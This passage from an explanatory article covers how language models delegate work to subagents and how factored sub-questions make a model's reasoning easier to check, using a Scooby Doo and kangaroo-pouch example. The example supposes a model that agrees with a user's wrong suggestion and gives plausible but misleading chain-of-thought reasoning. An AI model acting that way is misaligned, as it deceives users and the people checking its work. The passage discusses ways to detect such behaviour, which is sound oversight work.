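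For very long inputs and procedures, the results above show that delegating to separate contexts can work better than a good prompt in a single context. Commercial products now use this method too. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes how Claude Code can pass tasks to subagents, each with its own context.

But models don't reliably delegate well on their own. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 used subagents only sporadically on long documents, and sometimes handed a subagent the entire original question. According to the paper, this is because neither pretraining nor later training as agents teaches models to split up a context. Dedicated training can teach it, though. *SEARCH-R* (2026) reports that a small model trained to write sub-questions improved F1 by a relative 23.9% over untrained models given the same instructions.

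The two approaches are therefore less opposed than the dispute suggests. Developers can train a model end to end and still have it delegate. They can also use written decomposition to train a model that no longer needs it, as Shin and colleagues did. Ought's project was likewise meant from the start to support iterated distillation and amplification, AI researcher Paul Christiano's proposal to train a model on what a person and many assistants can work out together. If that training succeeds, the model may give the same answers without writing the steps.

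Models will most likely delegate large tasks and answer small questions internally. This delegation won't automatically be transparent, because developers adopt it mainly to save space in the context. In *SemaClaw* (2026), for example, the main model receives a subagent's result but not its reasoning. This keeps the main context short, but anyone who wants to check the work needs a separate record of what each subagent saw and wrote.

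### One question answered in three ways

The Scooby Doo question comes from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who use it to illustrate their methods. The table adds a direct answer for comparison.

| Method | What the model writes | What a checker can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "No" | Whether the answer is right |
| Chain of thought | Scooby resembles a Great Dane and weighs about 150 pounds. A pouch is about the size of a small pillowcase. He wouldn't fit. | Each claim and the conclusion, all written with the original question in view |
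| Factored sub-questions | Scooby is a Great Dane. Great Danes stand 32 to 36 inches tall. A pouch is about 12 inches deep and 8 inches wide. The answer is no. | Each answer separately, what each call saw, and whether the conclusion follows |

Now suppose the user adds, "I think the answer is yes," and this leads the model to agree. If the model answers directly, the checker sees only a wrong "yes". With chain of thought, the model might write that a large kangaroo's pouch stretches enough to hold a big dog. A checker who knows little about kangaroos could believe this and would have no sign that the user's suggestion had prompted it.

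With factored sub-questions, the call that estimates the size of the pouch doesn't include the user's suggestion, so it should still return 12 inches. The final call can still return "yes", but that answer would contradict measurements the checker can read. The checker can also focus on the calls that split the question and chose the answer, since only those included the suggestion.

To test whether the final call used the sub-answers, the checker can then change the pouch's depth from 12 inches to 5 feet and its width to match. If the answer stays "no", the model may have ignored the measurements, or it may have rejected them because no kangaroo has such a pouch. Asking about an invented animal would remove this ambiguity, because the model could get the size of its pouch only from the sub-answer.
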